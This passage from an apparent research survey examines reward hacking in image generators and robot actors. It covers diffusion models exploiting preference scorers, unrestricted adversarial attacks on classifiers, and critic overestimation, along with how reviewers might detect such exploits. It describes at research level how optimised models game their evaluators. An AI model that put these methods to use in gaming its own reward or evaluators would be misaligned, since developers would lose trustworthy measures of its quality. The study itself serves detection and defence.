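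Two attempts to prevent the collapse failed. The first used dropout, which randomly switched off part of the aesthetic predictor, but the pictures still collapsed at a dropout rate of 95%. The second added a bonus for differences between pictures in the same batch. A large bonus made the pictures more varied, but it lowered their aesthetic scores and could make them look overly stylised.

This kind of reward hacking is visible only across a set of pictures, which would show that the model had stopped responding to its prompts. A critic shown just one of the final pictures might find it attractive. An attacker who changes one image at a time cannot produce this failure, so tests that use such attacks would not detect it.

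Reward models trained on human preferences also changed the style of the pictures. HPSv2, which was trained on people's choices between pairs of images, generally encouraged more colourful and less photorealistic pictures. After long training, the generator drew detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Two preference models can score such a change differently. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.2695 on the HPSv2 benchmark. Training on HPSv2 with the best version of DRaFT raised this to 0.3536. Training on PickScore, another model of human preferences, raised it to only 0.2870, about a fifth of the gain. The gap between the two results may partly reflect different tastes among the people who supplied the two sets of preferences, and may partly be peculiar to the HPSv2 network.

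### Steep slopes in the reward model

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. They suggest that a reward model is least reliable where a small change to the picture can change its score a lot. To measure this sharpness, they move the picture a short distance ρ against the gradient and record how far the score drops:

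S = average of [ r(x) − r(x − ρ·g/‖g‖) ]

For a small ρ, this is approximately ρ times the average length of the evaluator's gradient.

One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the sharpness of the images during training. It also scored the images with PickScore and ImageReward, two preference models not used in the training. Sharper images tended to get lower scores from both, with a correlation of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. Sharpness and the scores may both have drifted as training continued, so the correlations do not show that sharpness caused the lower scores.

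The remedy that Kim and Sim propose is to use a gradient from a slightly worse picture. At each step, their method moves the picture a distance ρ in the direction that lowers its score fastest, and computes the evaluator's gradient there. It makes a similar move with the generator's weights. They call this flattening the reward. The following results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts, and the training used only the first score:

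| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |

AlignProp and ReFL are related methods that differ in how they carry the gradient through the denoising steps. Kim and Sim say that the scores not used in training fell under DRaFT and AlignProp. But in their own figures, across two sets of prompts, PickScore fell slightly in three of the four comparisons with the untrained model, and ImageReward rose in all four.

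Flattening also greatly raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score, which was the score used in training. This suggests that exploiting HPSv2.1 too well was not AlignProp's only problem, since fixing that alone would not be expected to raise the score further. The flattened gradient may be easier to follow. ReFL without flattening beat flattened AlignProp on all three scores, so in this comparison the method with the higher training score also did better on the two checks. However, all three scores come from learned models and could share some errors. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human annotators, but say it was too small for definite conclusions.

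The protective claim can be tested against the DRaFT run that flattened the reward only in pixel space. PickScore rose from 20.67 to 20.82 and ImageReward from 0.126 to 0.182. If the generator already removed whatever makes the pixel gradient unreliable, a small correction to that gradient should have had little effect. The gains are small, but they suggest that the generator does not remove all of the unreliable part.

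It is less clear that this part is fine noise. An evaluator that strongly overrates saturated colours would also have a large gradient, and Kim and Sim do not separate smooth directions from fine ones. The correction is also puzzlingly small. By the formula, their best setting of ρ = 0.01 moves each value of a 512 by 512 picture by only about 0.00001. The evaluator's gradient would have to change over very short distances for such a small move to help, unless their program scales the step differently.

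### Training on scores alone

Methods such as DRaFT need a differentiable reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with reinforcement-learning methods that need only the score. In the latter, the model generates several images, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

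Such training is unlikely to discover an adversarial perturbation pixel by pixel, whatever the architecture. Random noise barely changed the score in the weighted-sum example. A method that samples pictures would have to learn from score changes that small, and differences in visible content will usually change the score much more. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a network filters the evaluator's gradient, but they show other ways a generator can raise a score.

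#### Duplicated limbs and merged animals

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro-1B, which generates pictures as sequences of discrete tokens. They used four rewards:

- HPS, the human preference score that DRaFT also used.
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.
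- HPS and GDino together.

Each reward improved the measures closest to it at the expense of others. Training on HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the accuracy of objects and their arrangement. GDino and ORM had the opposite effect. The pictures became oversaturated only when HPS was part of the reward.

Structural errors appeared with every reward. The pictures showed duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets, and in one case a human body with a bear's head. To see whether the evaluators noticed such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had visible artifacts and one that did not. They counted how often each evaluator preferred the clean picture:

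| Evaluator | Preferred the clean picture | Tie | Preferred the picture with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of the 202 pairs, which could plausibly be chance. GDino and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. The Aesthetic Score gave the picture with artifacts a higher score in 58% of pairs, so training on it might encourage artifacts.

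An evaluator that cannot detect an error neither penalizes nor rewards it, so duplicated limbs may persist through training, and some may have been there before it. In a separate benchmark, GPT-4o rated how realistic the images were. The original 1B model scored 0.355, and training with any of the four rewards raised the score to between 0.410 and 0.481. Hong and colleagues found that none of the rewards meaningfully reduced artifacts during training, but this does not show that training created them.

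The 7B version provides better evidence of harm. Its realism score fell from 0.547 to 0.475 after training on HPS and to 0.517 after training on GDino, but it rose slightly with the other two rewards.

Hong and colleagues then added a reward for pictures without artifacts, using a vision-language model with an automatically improved prompt. Combined with HPS, this reward raised the 1B model's realism from 0.452 to 0.576. Both runs used the same generator architecture, so the improvement came from what the evaluators could detect.

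#### Noise and ripples

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, report that fine-tuned image models can exploit a reward through extreme saturation or visual noise, citing DRaFT and a study of video generation. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using two rewards and found that it produced noisy pictures. One reward measured whether text-recognition software could correctly read the words in the picture. The other, GenEval, measured whether the picture had the right objects, colours and positions.

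Training on either reward without a KL penalty led to noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. Pictures from the model trained on GenEval also had Gibbs artifacts, which are ripples beside sharp edges. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 in 2,000 steps, while HPSv3, a newer human preference score not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73.

The noise may be a side effect of training rather than the cause of the higher reward. Both rewards are largely unaffected by the quality of the background, so training could damage it without lowering either one. To test this, one could smooth the noise away and score the pictures again. The noise would be an exploit if the GenEval score fell, and a side effect if it stayed the same. Without such a test, these pictures show that a fine-tuned diffusion model can drift into visible noise, but not that the noise raises the score.

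The training method may be a source of noise. He and colleagues used GRPO, which generates a group of pictures for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 24 pictures in a group score almost the same, the division turns tiny differences into large training signals. For example, if a group averages 0.9000 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, a picture that scores 0.9001 is treated as a full standard deviation better than average. Removing the division helped a little, raising the HPSv3 score after training on GenEval from 6.73 to 6.91.

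A KL penalty on every picture helped much more. HPSv3 ended at 10.17, above its starting value, but GenEval reached only 0.81. GARDO applies a stronger penalty to only about a tenth of the pictures, those ranked much higher by the training reward than by two other reward models. It also gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group, and it periodically updates the penalty's reference model. With GARDO, GenEval reached 0.95, with HPSv3 at 9.27. All these runs fine-tuned the same network with the same LoRA rank, so the architecture cannot explain why some damaged the pictures much more than others.

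### Which exploits does the protective claim predict?

It helps to sort the results by what changed in the picture, and by whether the optimiser had access to the evaluator's gradient:

| What changed | With the evaluator's gradient | With scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise and other fine detail | High-frequency texture when the reward asked for it | Noise and ripples with rewards for text and objects |
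| Texture and colour | Cat-like fur on other animals, and more colourful, less photorealistic pictures | Oversaturated colours when HPS was part of the reward |
| Structure | An octopus with extra arms when the reward asked for fine detail | Duplicated limbs, merged objects and distorted shapes |

The collapse to a single picture has no place in the table because it is a property of the whole set.

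If the protective claim is right, adversarial pixel noise should be absent or appear late in training, and none of these experiments clearly contradicts that. The high-frequency textures scored well on a fixed formula for compression error, so they did not fool a learned evaluator, and the noise in GARDO's comparison runs may have been a side effect. But this is weak support, because the experiments relied on visible changes and scores, and the most dangerous noise would be too faint to see.

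The claim also holds only if the results in the second and third rows are harmless. The cat-like fur is the clearest counterexample, because the reward came from a classifier and the pictures moved towards its label without becoming cats. Oversaturation under HPS is a similar error in a reward model that developers use. The structural errors are more ambiguous. They show that evaluators fail to detect serious faults, but training rewards those faults only if the evaluator scores the faulty picture higher, as the Aesthetic Score did in most pairs.

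Hong and colleagues credit an earlier study of large-scale reinforcement learning for diffusion models with the hypothesis that methods with access to the reward's gradient are more prone to hacking. The table neither supports nor refutes this, because its two columns differ in generator, reward and amount of training. One could test it by training two copies of the same generator on the same reward, one with each kind of method, until their scores were equal, and then comparing their pictures. If the gradient mattered mainly because it revealed fine patterns, the difference should largely disappear when the evaluator scored slightly blurred copies of the pictures.

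## Can smooth or realistic images still fool an evaluator?

If evaluators were vulnerable mainly to unstructured pixel noise, an attacker who could submit only smooth or realistic images would rarely succeed. Researchers have tested three restrictions of this kind on image classifiers:

- In a low-frequency attack, the change to the picture may contain only slowly varying patterns.
- In a generator-based attack, the picture must come from a generative model trained on real images.
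- In a word-only attack, the attacker chooses the words of a prompt, and a text-to-image model draws the picture.

Generator-based and word-only attacks produce "unrestricted adversarial examples", so called because the attacker does not have to keep each pixel close to its value in an original image.

### Smooth perturbations

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, rewrote pictures as sums of cosine waves, as JPEG compression does. They took a standard attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label, and let it use only the waves with the lowest frequencies:

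| Share of the waves available | Success rate | Mean squared change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 1/64 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 1/256 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/1,024 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

With only 1/64 of the waves, the attack still fooled the classifier on every image. The squared change was 2.5 times as large, so a typical pixel value moved by about 0.008 instead of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and his co-authors describe even these smoother perturbations as imperceptible.

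That increase is small, given that the attacker loses 63 of every 64 variables. If the classifier's score were linear and its gradient were spread evenly over all the waves, the lowest 1/64 of them would contain 1/64 of the gradient's squared length, and the squared change would have to be 64 times as large. An increase of only 2.5 times implies that about 40% of the squared length lies in those waves. Real classifiers are not linear, so the estimate is rough. But it does address how much of an evaluator's gradient lies in patterns that a smooth generator can produce, which the noise-fitting experiments left open. For this classifier, a generator that blocked all the higher frequencies would still leave the attacker with most of the advantage.

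Even without optimisation, smooth (low-frequency) random noise fooled the classifier more often than random pixel noise of the same size.

Guo and colleagues also point out that unrestricted attacks almost always find high-frequency solutions. The premise that adversarial images look like noise therefore describes fairly well what a pixel-level attacker finds, but it is a poor guide to which images would fool an evaluator.

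Restricting an attack to low-frequency waves reduces its success rate more on small pictures. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures. Their success rate fell from 54.6% when they used all the waves to 26.5% when they used only the lowest 1/64.

### Hardening the evaluator against noise

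The classifier in the CIFAR-10 test had gone through adversarial training. In this standard defence, a developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Sharma and his co-authors also tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition on larger photographs from ImageNet. Each defence put a filter, such as a trained denoiser, in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

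The study compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of waves in each case. The low-frequency attacks always did best, so having fewer variables cannot explain their success. They were also about as effective against the defended classifiers as against an undefended one. The filter that won the competition added no protection against them.

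Against the undefended classifier, however, the low-frequency attack did slightly worse than one that could use all frequencies. Smooth perturbations are especially effective against defended classifiers because the defences mostly remove other weaknesses, not because smooth perturbations are especially powerful in general.

*Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports that perturbations computed from an adversarially trained ImageNet model had more of their energy at low frequencies than those computed from an ordinary model.

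A developer who combines a hardened evaluator with a generator that is slow to produce noise gets overlapping protection, because both measures work mainly against fine patterns. The smooth weaknesses that remain are the ones the generator can reach soonest.

Stronger retraining of the evaluator may work better. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) combined adversarial training with a second objective that trained CLIP to give low scores to images made by following its own gradient. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels then produced realistic pictures, without the augmentations that Fort and Whitaker needed. So whether an attack produces static depends on the evaluator as well as on which variables the attacker optimizes.

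### Searching a frozen generator

A low-frequency attack still starts from somebody's photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, created their images from scratch, with a GAN that takes random noise and a label, such as the digit 3. They froze the GAN and searched for noise that satisfied three conditions:

- The classifier under attack gives the wrong label.
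- The noise stays close to a randomly drawn starting point, which keeps the images varied.
- A second classifier still recognises the intended digit.

Five people then labelled each image, and an attack counted as a success only if most of them chose the intended digit.

The targets included two classifiers with certified defences, meaning a mathematical proof that, for a given share of images, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the label. For the stronger one, the proof covered 94.2% of test images, so an attack within that limit could succeed on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues succeeded with 88.8% of their new images. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images.

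They also attacked three adversarially trained classifiers, choosing in advance which wrong label each image should receive. In a variant of the attack, they let the optimiser add a limited amount of free pixel noise to the GAN's output:

| Classifier's task | Small-perturbation attack | GAN search | GAN search plus pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
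| Gender from faces | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues warn against comparing the first column directly with the others, because the small-perturbation attacks could aim for any wrong label but had to stay within a size limit. The last two columns are a better test of the noise premise. Adding pixel noise clearly helped the attack on only one of the three tasks, though it should have helped a great deal if such noise were the main weakness. These classifiers had been trained to resist pixel noise, so adding it might help more against an ordinary classifier.

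Song and colleagues' explanation applies the adding-up argument behind the panda example to the numbers that make up the GAN's input noise. The effect is weaker with fewer variables, but it disappears only when there are very few.

The attack had limits. For the digit 1, people accepted only 48.3% of the images made to attack one certified defence and 57.3% of those made to attack the other. The successful images also transferred poorly, and an ordinary network of a different design mislabelled only 7.3% of those made to fool one adversarially trained digit classifier. A developer who checked the scores with a second evaluator would probably have noticed most of these exploits.

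### Training a generator to attack

The problem that motivated *FuseDream*, a recoloured dog with a high score for "cat", also came from searching a frozen generator. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) is closer to policy training because the attacker trains a pretrained GAN's weights against the target classifier. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the search by Song and colleagues.

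Adversarial training quickly stopped the attack that searched a frozen GAN, because the classifier could learn to correctly label the images that GAN was able to produce. It failed against the attack that trained the GAN, because changing the weights let the GAN produce new images. Policy training also changes the weights, so it removes the limit that made the frozen GAN easier to defend against.

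More recent attacks use diffusion models. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds the target classifier's gradient to the image at each denoising step. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats the attack as preference alignment, the kind of training developers use to fit an image model to human ratings. Policy training and adversarial attacks are thus similar enough that attackers can use developers' methods.

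### Ordinary words

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) restricted the attacker much further in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*. The attacker could only fill gaps in a template for prompts about an animal, using words from fixed lists for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The weather list had eight entries, and if all seven lists were that long, there would be about 2.1 million possible prompts.

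The text-to-image model Midjourney generated the pictures. A genetic algorithm started with 20 random prompts per animal, kept those whose pictures the classifier most often mislabelled, and recombined their words for up to eight generations. Prompts also scored somewhat higher when CLIP matched their pictures to the right animal. The search used neither the classifier's gradient nor Midjourney's weights.

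| Prompts | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|
| A plain request for the animal | 4.1% |
| Random words in the gaps | 36.5% |
| Words chosen by the search | 84.7% |

Random words already caused many errors, so part of the result comes from unusual scenes rather than the search. Midjourney may also have caused some errors by failing to draw a recognisable animal. Ten volunteers rated how much of the intended animal remained, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.1 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it. An evaluator's score contains no such term unless the developer adds one, so a policy network under the same pressure could produce images in which the animal is hard to recognise.

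Zhu and his co-authors then looked for words that were common in the most successful prompts, such as "foggy", "stretching", "green" and "wearing clothes". They searched Google for real photographs that matched such descriptions, and the classifier mislabelled 42% of them, compared with 14% for random descriptions. Each sample had only about 50 photographs. No optimiser had altered these photographs, so a hidden adversarial perturbation cannot explain the errors.

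The attack also transferred better than the GAN search did. Pictures selected to fool a ResNet classifier fooled two adversarially trained networks of other designs 88% and 91% of the time. Different classifiers seem to fail on the same scenes, so a second evaluator is a weaker check on this kind of exploit.

Word-only attacks also bypass the protection that shared weights offer, because a single prompt from this search fooled the classifier on most of the images Midjourney generated from it. A policy network could do something similar by adding fog to everything.

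### Why exploits can lie in plain sight

A classifier learns to use whatever evidence helps it predict its training labels, even if a person wouldn't rely on it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people, using about 49,000 trials with 97 observers. It concluded that the networks relied too much on the texture of objects and too little on their overall shape.

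An invented example shows how this creates an exploit. Suppose a classifier decides between "cat" and "bear" by adding up evidence on a log-odds scale. A cat's outline adds 2 and a bear's subtracts 2, while a cat's fur adds 4 and a bear's subtracts 4. A photograph of a cat scores +6, or a 99.8% probability of "cat", and one of a bear scores −6. In photographs the outline and fur nearly always belong to the same animal, so these weights cause almost no mistakes and training does little to correct them.

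An image with a bear's outline and a cat's fur scores +2, or an 88% probability of "cat". An optimiser that starts from a bear gains 8 points by changing the fur to a cat's, but only 4 by changing the outline. If both changes are equally easy, it will change the fur first, as happened with DRaFT's cat-textured animals.

Texture may also explain some of the words that Zhu and colleagues found, though they did not test this. Fog washes out an animal's coat, clothes cover it, and green is the wrong colour for it. Texture does not explain stretching, which changes the animal's outline. Backgrounds can mislead a classifier in the same way if the training photographs nearly always show an animal in one kind of place.

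Song and colleagues give a more general explanation. Ordinary training makes a classifier accurate on pictures like those it was trained on, but doesn't guarantee accuracy on others. A realistic picture can still be unlike the training pictures. A generator is useful because it can combine familiar parts in new ways, but doing so also makes such pictures more common.

Geirhos and colleagues found that training networks on a modified version of ImageNet that encourages them to rely on shape made them more robust. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) continues this work. Such training should reduce the reward for the cat's fur, but an optimiser could then search for errors in how the evaluator judges shape.

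### Do people notice?

Whether these exploits are harmless depends partly on whether anyone would see them. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures from one of six attacks, which either recoloured a photograph or altered it with a diffusion model. The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier. Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, for the same ratings:

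| Attack | Method | Success rate | Mean human rating | GPT-4o suspected a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 88.7% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 61.4% |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 29.5% |

Real photographs averaged between +0.59 and +1.03, so people could tell every attack from a real photograph. This is good evidence for the other side of the argument, because the attacks had been presented as natural-looking.

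In Fazlija and colleagues' figures for six attacks, those that were more successful against the classifier tended to be easier to notice, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between success and visibility. The most and least successful attacks were also the most and least obvious. Fazlija and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success does not correlate with how hard an attack is to notice. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if fooling a hardened classifier takes a large change.

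The study probably overstates how often an ordinary evaluator would notice a change. The participants had passed a test in spotting modified pictures and knew what to look for. The classifier's resistance to small changes may also have forced the attacks to make cruder ones, as Fazlija and colleagues point out, and subtler changes might go unnoticed.

Song and colleagues made a more informative comparison by matching the attacks' success rates. They increased the size of an ordinary pixel attack until it fooled a certified classifier about as often as their GAN images did. Given one attacked image and one real one, people identified the attacked image 92.9% of the time for the pixel attack and 76.8% for the GAN images, where guessing would give 50%. Against the other certified classifier, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. When the evaluator already resists faint noise, restricting an attack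 to realistic images can therefore make the attack harder to notice.

Sharma and colleagues found that people could see smooth, low-frequency perturbations but not ordinary ones when each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, about nine times the change in the panda example. The smooth perturbations did not alter what the pictures appeared to show.

Most of these numbers are out of date. The attacks by Guo, Sharma, Song and Zhu and their colleagues date from 2018 to 2024, and the 2025 SCOOTER study targeted a classifier from 2020. None of the experiments tested the large vision-language models that can serve as evaluators in 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who found in 2026 that the preference model HPS barely favoured pictures without visible artifacts. In newer work, *IDATA* (2026) uses diffusion models to create attacks that transfer between classifiers,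 and *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) looks for natural changes that cause errors.

### Is a visible exploit safer?

Faint static that raises a score does little harm to the person looking at the picture, but the score no longer measures quality, and nobody can tell this from the pictures. A reviewer can notice a visible exploit, such as bears with cat's fur, but users receive these pictures until somebody fixes the problem.

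Which kind of exploit is worse depends on how the developer uses the evaluator's score. If the score is used only to train an image model, static mainly wastes training, while a visible exploit spoils the product. If the same evaluator also decides which pictures to release, invisible exploits become more dangerous, because unsuitable pictures could pass the check without raising suspicion.

A generator that could not produce static could still fool the evaluator, because the optimiser might turn to visible structure instead. That failure would take more optimisation to reach than static and would be easier to detect.

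An exploit is easier to detect when it affects more pictures. If it appears in 30% of a model's pictures, a reviewer who looks at ten has a 97% chance of seeing at least one example. If it appears in only 1%, because it works only for certain prompts, the chance is under 10%, and the reviewer would need about 300 pictures to reach 95%. Shared weights make detection easier because the exploits that are easiest to learn tend to affect many pictures. But the reviewer must also recognise the fault. Extra limbs are obvious in a single picture, but a gradual drift towards brighter colours may be clear only beside pictures from the original model.

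Automated review would be cheaper than human review. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could check 2,966 pictures for about $4.90, compared with about £215 for one of their human studies. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only about 4% of real photographs, but it missed 71% of the pictures from AdvPP, the least obvious attack. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test this.

Standard measures of image quality were less reliable. Natural Color Fool, the attack people found most obvious, scored as the closest to real photographs on a widely used kind of measure that compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. This may partly be due to sample size, because such measures tend to give small sets worse scores, and Natural Color Fool had about eleven times as many pictures as AdvPP. Either way, a developer who relied on this measure alone could have missed obviously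 unrealistic images, such as bright red lizards.

After catching an exploit, the developer can add the faulty pictures to the evaluator's training data. But the GAN trained against its classifier kept finding new errors after the classifier had learned from earlier ones, so the developer would have to keep reviewing pictures for as long as the generator trains.

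## Does the argument carry over to robot actions and text?

The image experiments depend on spatial smoothness. Many convolutional generators are slow to fit noise because neighbouring pixels in their output tend to change together. A robot's joints and the words in a vocabulary have no comparable spatial arrangement. If policy networks protect evaluators from adversarial outputs in these settings, they must do so through something other than spatial smoothness.

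### A few numbers per action

In robot control, researchers call the policy network an actor. It receives the state s, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, and outputs an action π(s), such as the force at each joint. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the actor afterwards. In the deterministic policy gradient method, each update moves the actor's weights φ in the direction

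average over s of ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇_φ π(s), evaluated at a = π(s)

This is the pathwise gradient again, with the state in place of the image generator's random input z.

Robot actions contain far fewer numbers than images do. An action for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has only three. In the weighted-sum example, changing 196,608 pixel values raises the score by about 13.8, while changing three numbers would raise it by about 0.0002. An exploit therefore needs either a large change to the action or a very steep slope in the critic, because there are too few numbers for many tiny changes to add up.

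The network also has little to filter, because the Jacobian for any one state has only three rows. There are at most three patterns to damp, and none is fine-grained like static. Any smoothness is in how actions vary between states. All states share the same weights, and networks learn slowly varying functions first, so an actor should be slow to learn a different exploit for each of many similar states. But if the critic overrates strong forces in every state, the actor can learn to use them in every state.

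### Actors exploit errors in the critic

The critic changes during training, unlike the fixed evaluator in the protective claim. It learns to match the target

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward just observed, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. The target includes the critic's own estimate for the actor's next action. If the actor has moved towards an action because the critic overrates it, the error enters the target for the previous state too.

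*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that, under some assumptions, updating an actor along the critic's gradient leads the critic to overestimate the actor's value. The proof compares this update with one of equal, small size along the gradient of the true value. The critic scores the first actor at least as high as the second, but the second actor's true value is at least as high as the first's. So if the critic does not underestimate the second actor on average, it cannot underestimate the first on average, and any difference between the two updates tends to make it overestimate the first.

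They then measured the effect in DDPG, a standard deterministic policy gradient method, on Hopper and a two-legged robot called Walker2d. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the actor's actual return. Another test on Hopper helps isolate the actor's role. When the actor stayed fixed, the critic's estimates settled similarly however quickly its targets followed its latest estimates, but when the actor was also training on those estimates, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge.

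TD3, the method that Fujimoto and colleagues propose, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It also adds random noise to the action in the target, because an actor can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic. This resembles the noise that Fort and Whitaker added to images before scoring them. Removing either component from TD3 gave these average returns:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
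|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower-of-two estimate | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without noise in the target action | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Taking the lower estimate made a large difference on three of the four robots, and the noise helped less. This suggests that narrow peaks were not the critics' main weakness. However, the components interact, and most did little when Fujimoto and colleagues added them one at a time.

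These results count against the protective claim, since an actor with only a few outputs still exploited its critic. But they don't show whether such an actor would exploit a fixed reward model. A critic learns partly from its own estimates, which can spread an error from state to state, but the rewards the robot collects can correct it. A fixed reward model isn't updated, so its errors neither spread nor get corrected in this way.

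### Actors miss the critic's best actions

There is also evidence that actors fail to find the actions their critics rate highest. An actor follows the critic's slope at its current action without comparing distant alternatives, so it can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the highest one. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) lists this among the reasons for not using an actor.

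Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, studied the problem with modified robot simulators. Only actions inside certain spheres had any effect, which gave the critic several separate peaks. Their remedy was to train extra actors. If the first actor proposes a₀, the second trains on an approximation of

max{ Q(s, a), Q(s, a₀) }

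This function is flat wherever the critic's score is below that of a₀, so any peaks below that score disappear. The robot then carries out the proposal with the highest critic score.

Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed the two extra ones. Its performance fell substantially, even though the critic was unchanged. The remaining actor had not found the best actions for that critic.

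The actor's architecture probably contributes little to this. If all three singular values are nonzero, an actor training on a single state stops only where the critic's slope is zero, and so does an optimiser that changes the three numbers directly, so both can get stuck on the same peak. Jain and colleagues argue that a larger actor would not help, because the peaks are in the space of actions, not weights.

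Getting stuck also doesn't specifically prevent exploitation. The single actor missed actions that really worked better. An actor that starts on the slope of a genuine peak may never reach a higher false one, but it will climb the false peak if it starts on that slope instead. On the ordinary versions of the simulators, where the critic's landscape was simpler, a single actor performed as well as several.

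### Optimising each action directly

A closer counterpart to the comparison between pixels and weights would adjust the action separately in every state. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) describes a method close to this. An ordinary actor outputs the mean and spread of its actions in one pass. The paper's network also receives the gradient of the critic-based training objective for the current state and uses it to revise the mean and spread, usually five times before the robot acts.

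Marino and colleagues measured how much the ordinary actor was missing by taking its output in 100 random states and continuing gradient ascent directly on the mean and spread. The extra gain, called the amortization gap, was small compared with the objective and made a negligible difference to the finished agent's performance. The ordinary actor had therefore already found most of what a local search could find, so its architecture can have done little to protect the critic.

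The difference mattered more during training. When training used the usual lower of two value estimates, the iterative method led to more overestimation and faster policy changes than the ordinary actor did. The ordinary actor's limits thus helped reduce the critic's overestimation.

Marino and colleagues replaced that protection by making the critic more cautious. The lower of two estimates equals their mean minus one standard deviation, so estimates of 10 and 14 give 12 − 2 = 10. Subtracting 2.5 standard deviations instead gives 7. The larger subtraction reduced the overestimation, and the iterative method matched or beat the ordinary actor on every task. The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) warns that without an accurate value estimate, a better optimiser can produce a worse policy on the real system.

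### Searching over strings of text

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The counterpart of the pixel-level attacker searches over arbitrary strings of tokens. This attacker has no equivalent of changing every pixel by 0.007, because the smallest change to a string is to replace, add or remove a whole token.

The usual way of training a language model against a reward model does not pass the reward model's gradient back through the sampled tokens, so the JJᵀ formula does not describe it. The same is true of the image models trained on scores alone. Any protection against adversarial outputs has to come from pretraining, which makes fluent text much more likely than a random string.

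This restriction only affects how likely a language model is to produce each string. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. Unless the developer excludes unlikely tokens during sampling, the model can produce any string that the attacker can, up to its maximum length.

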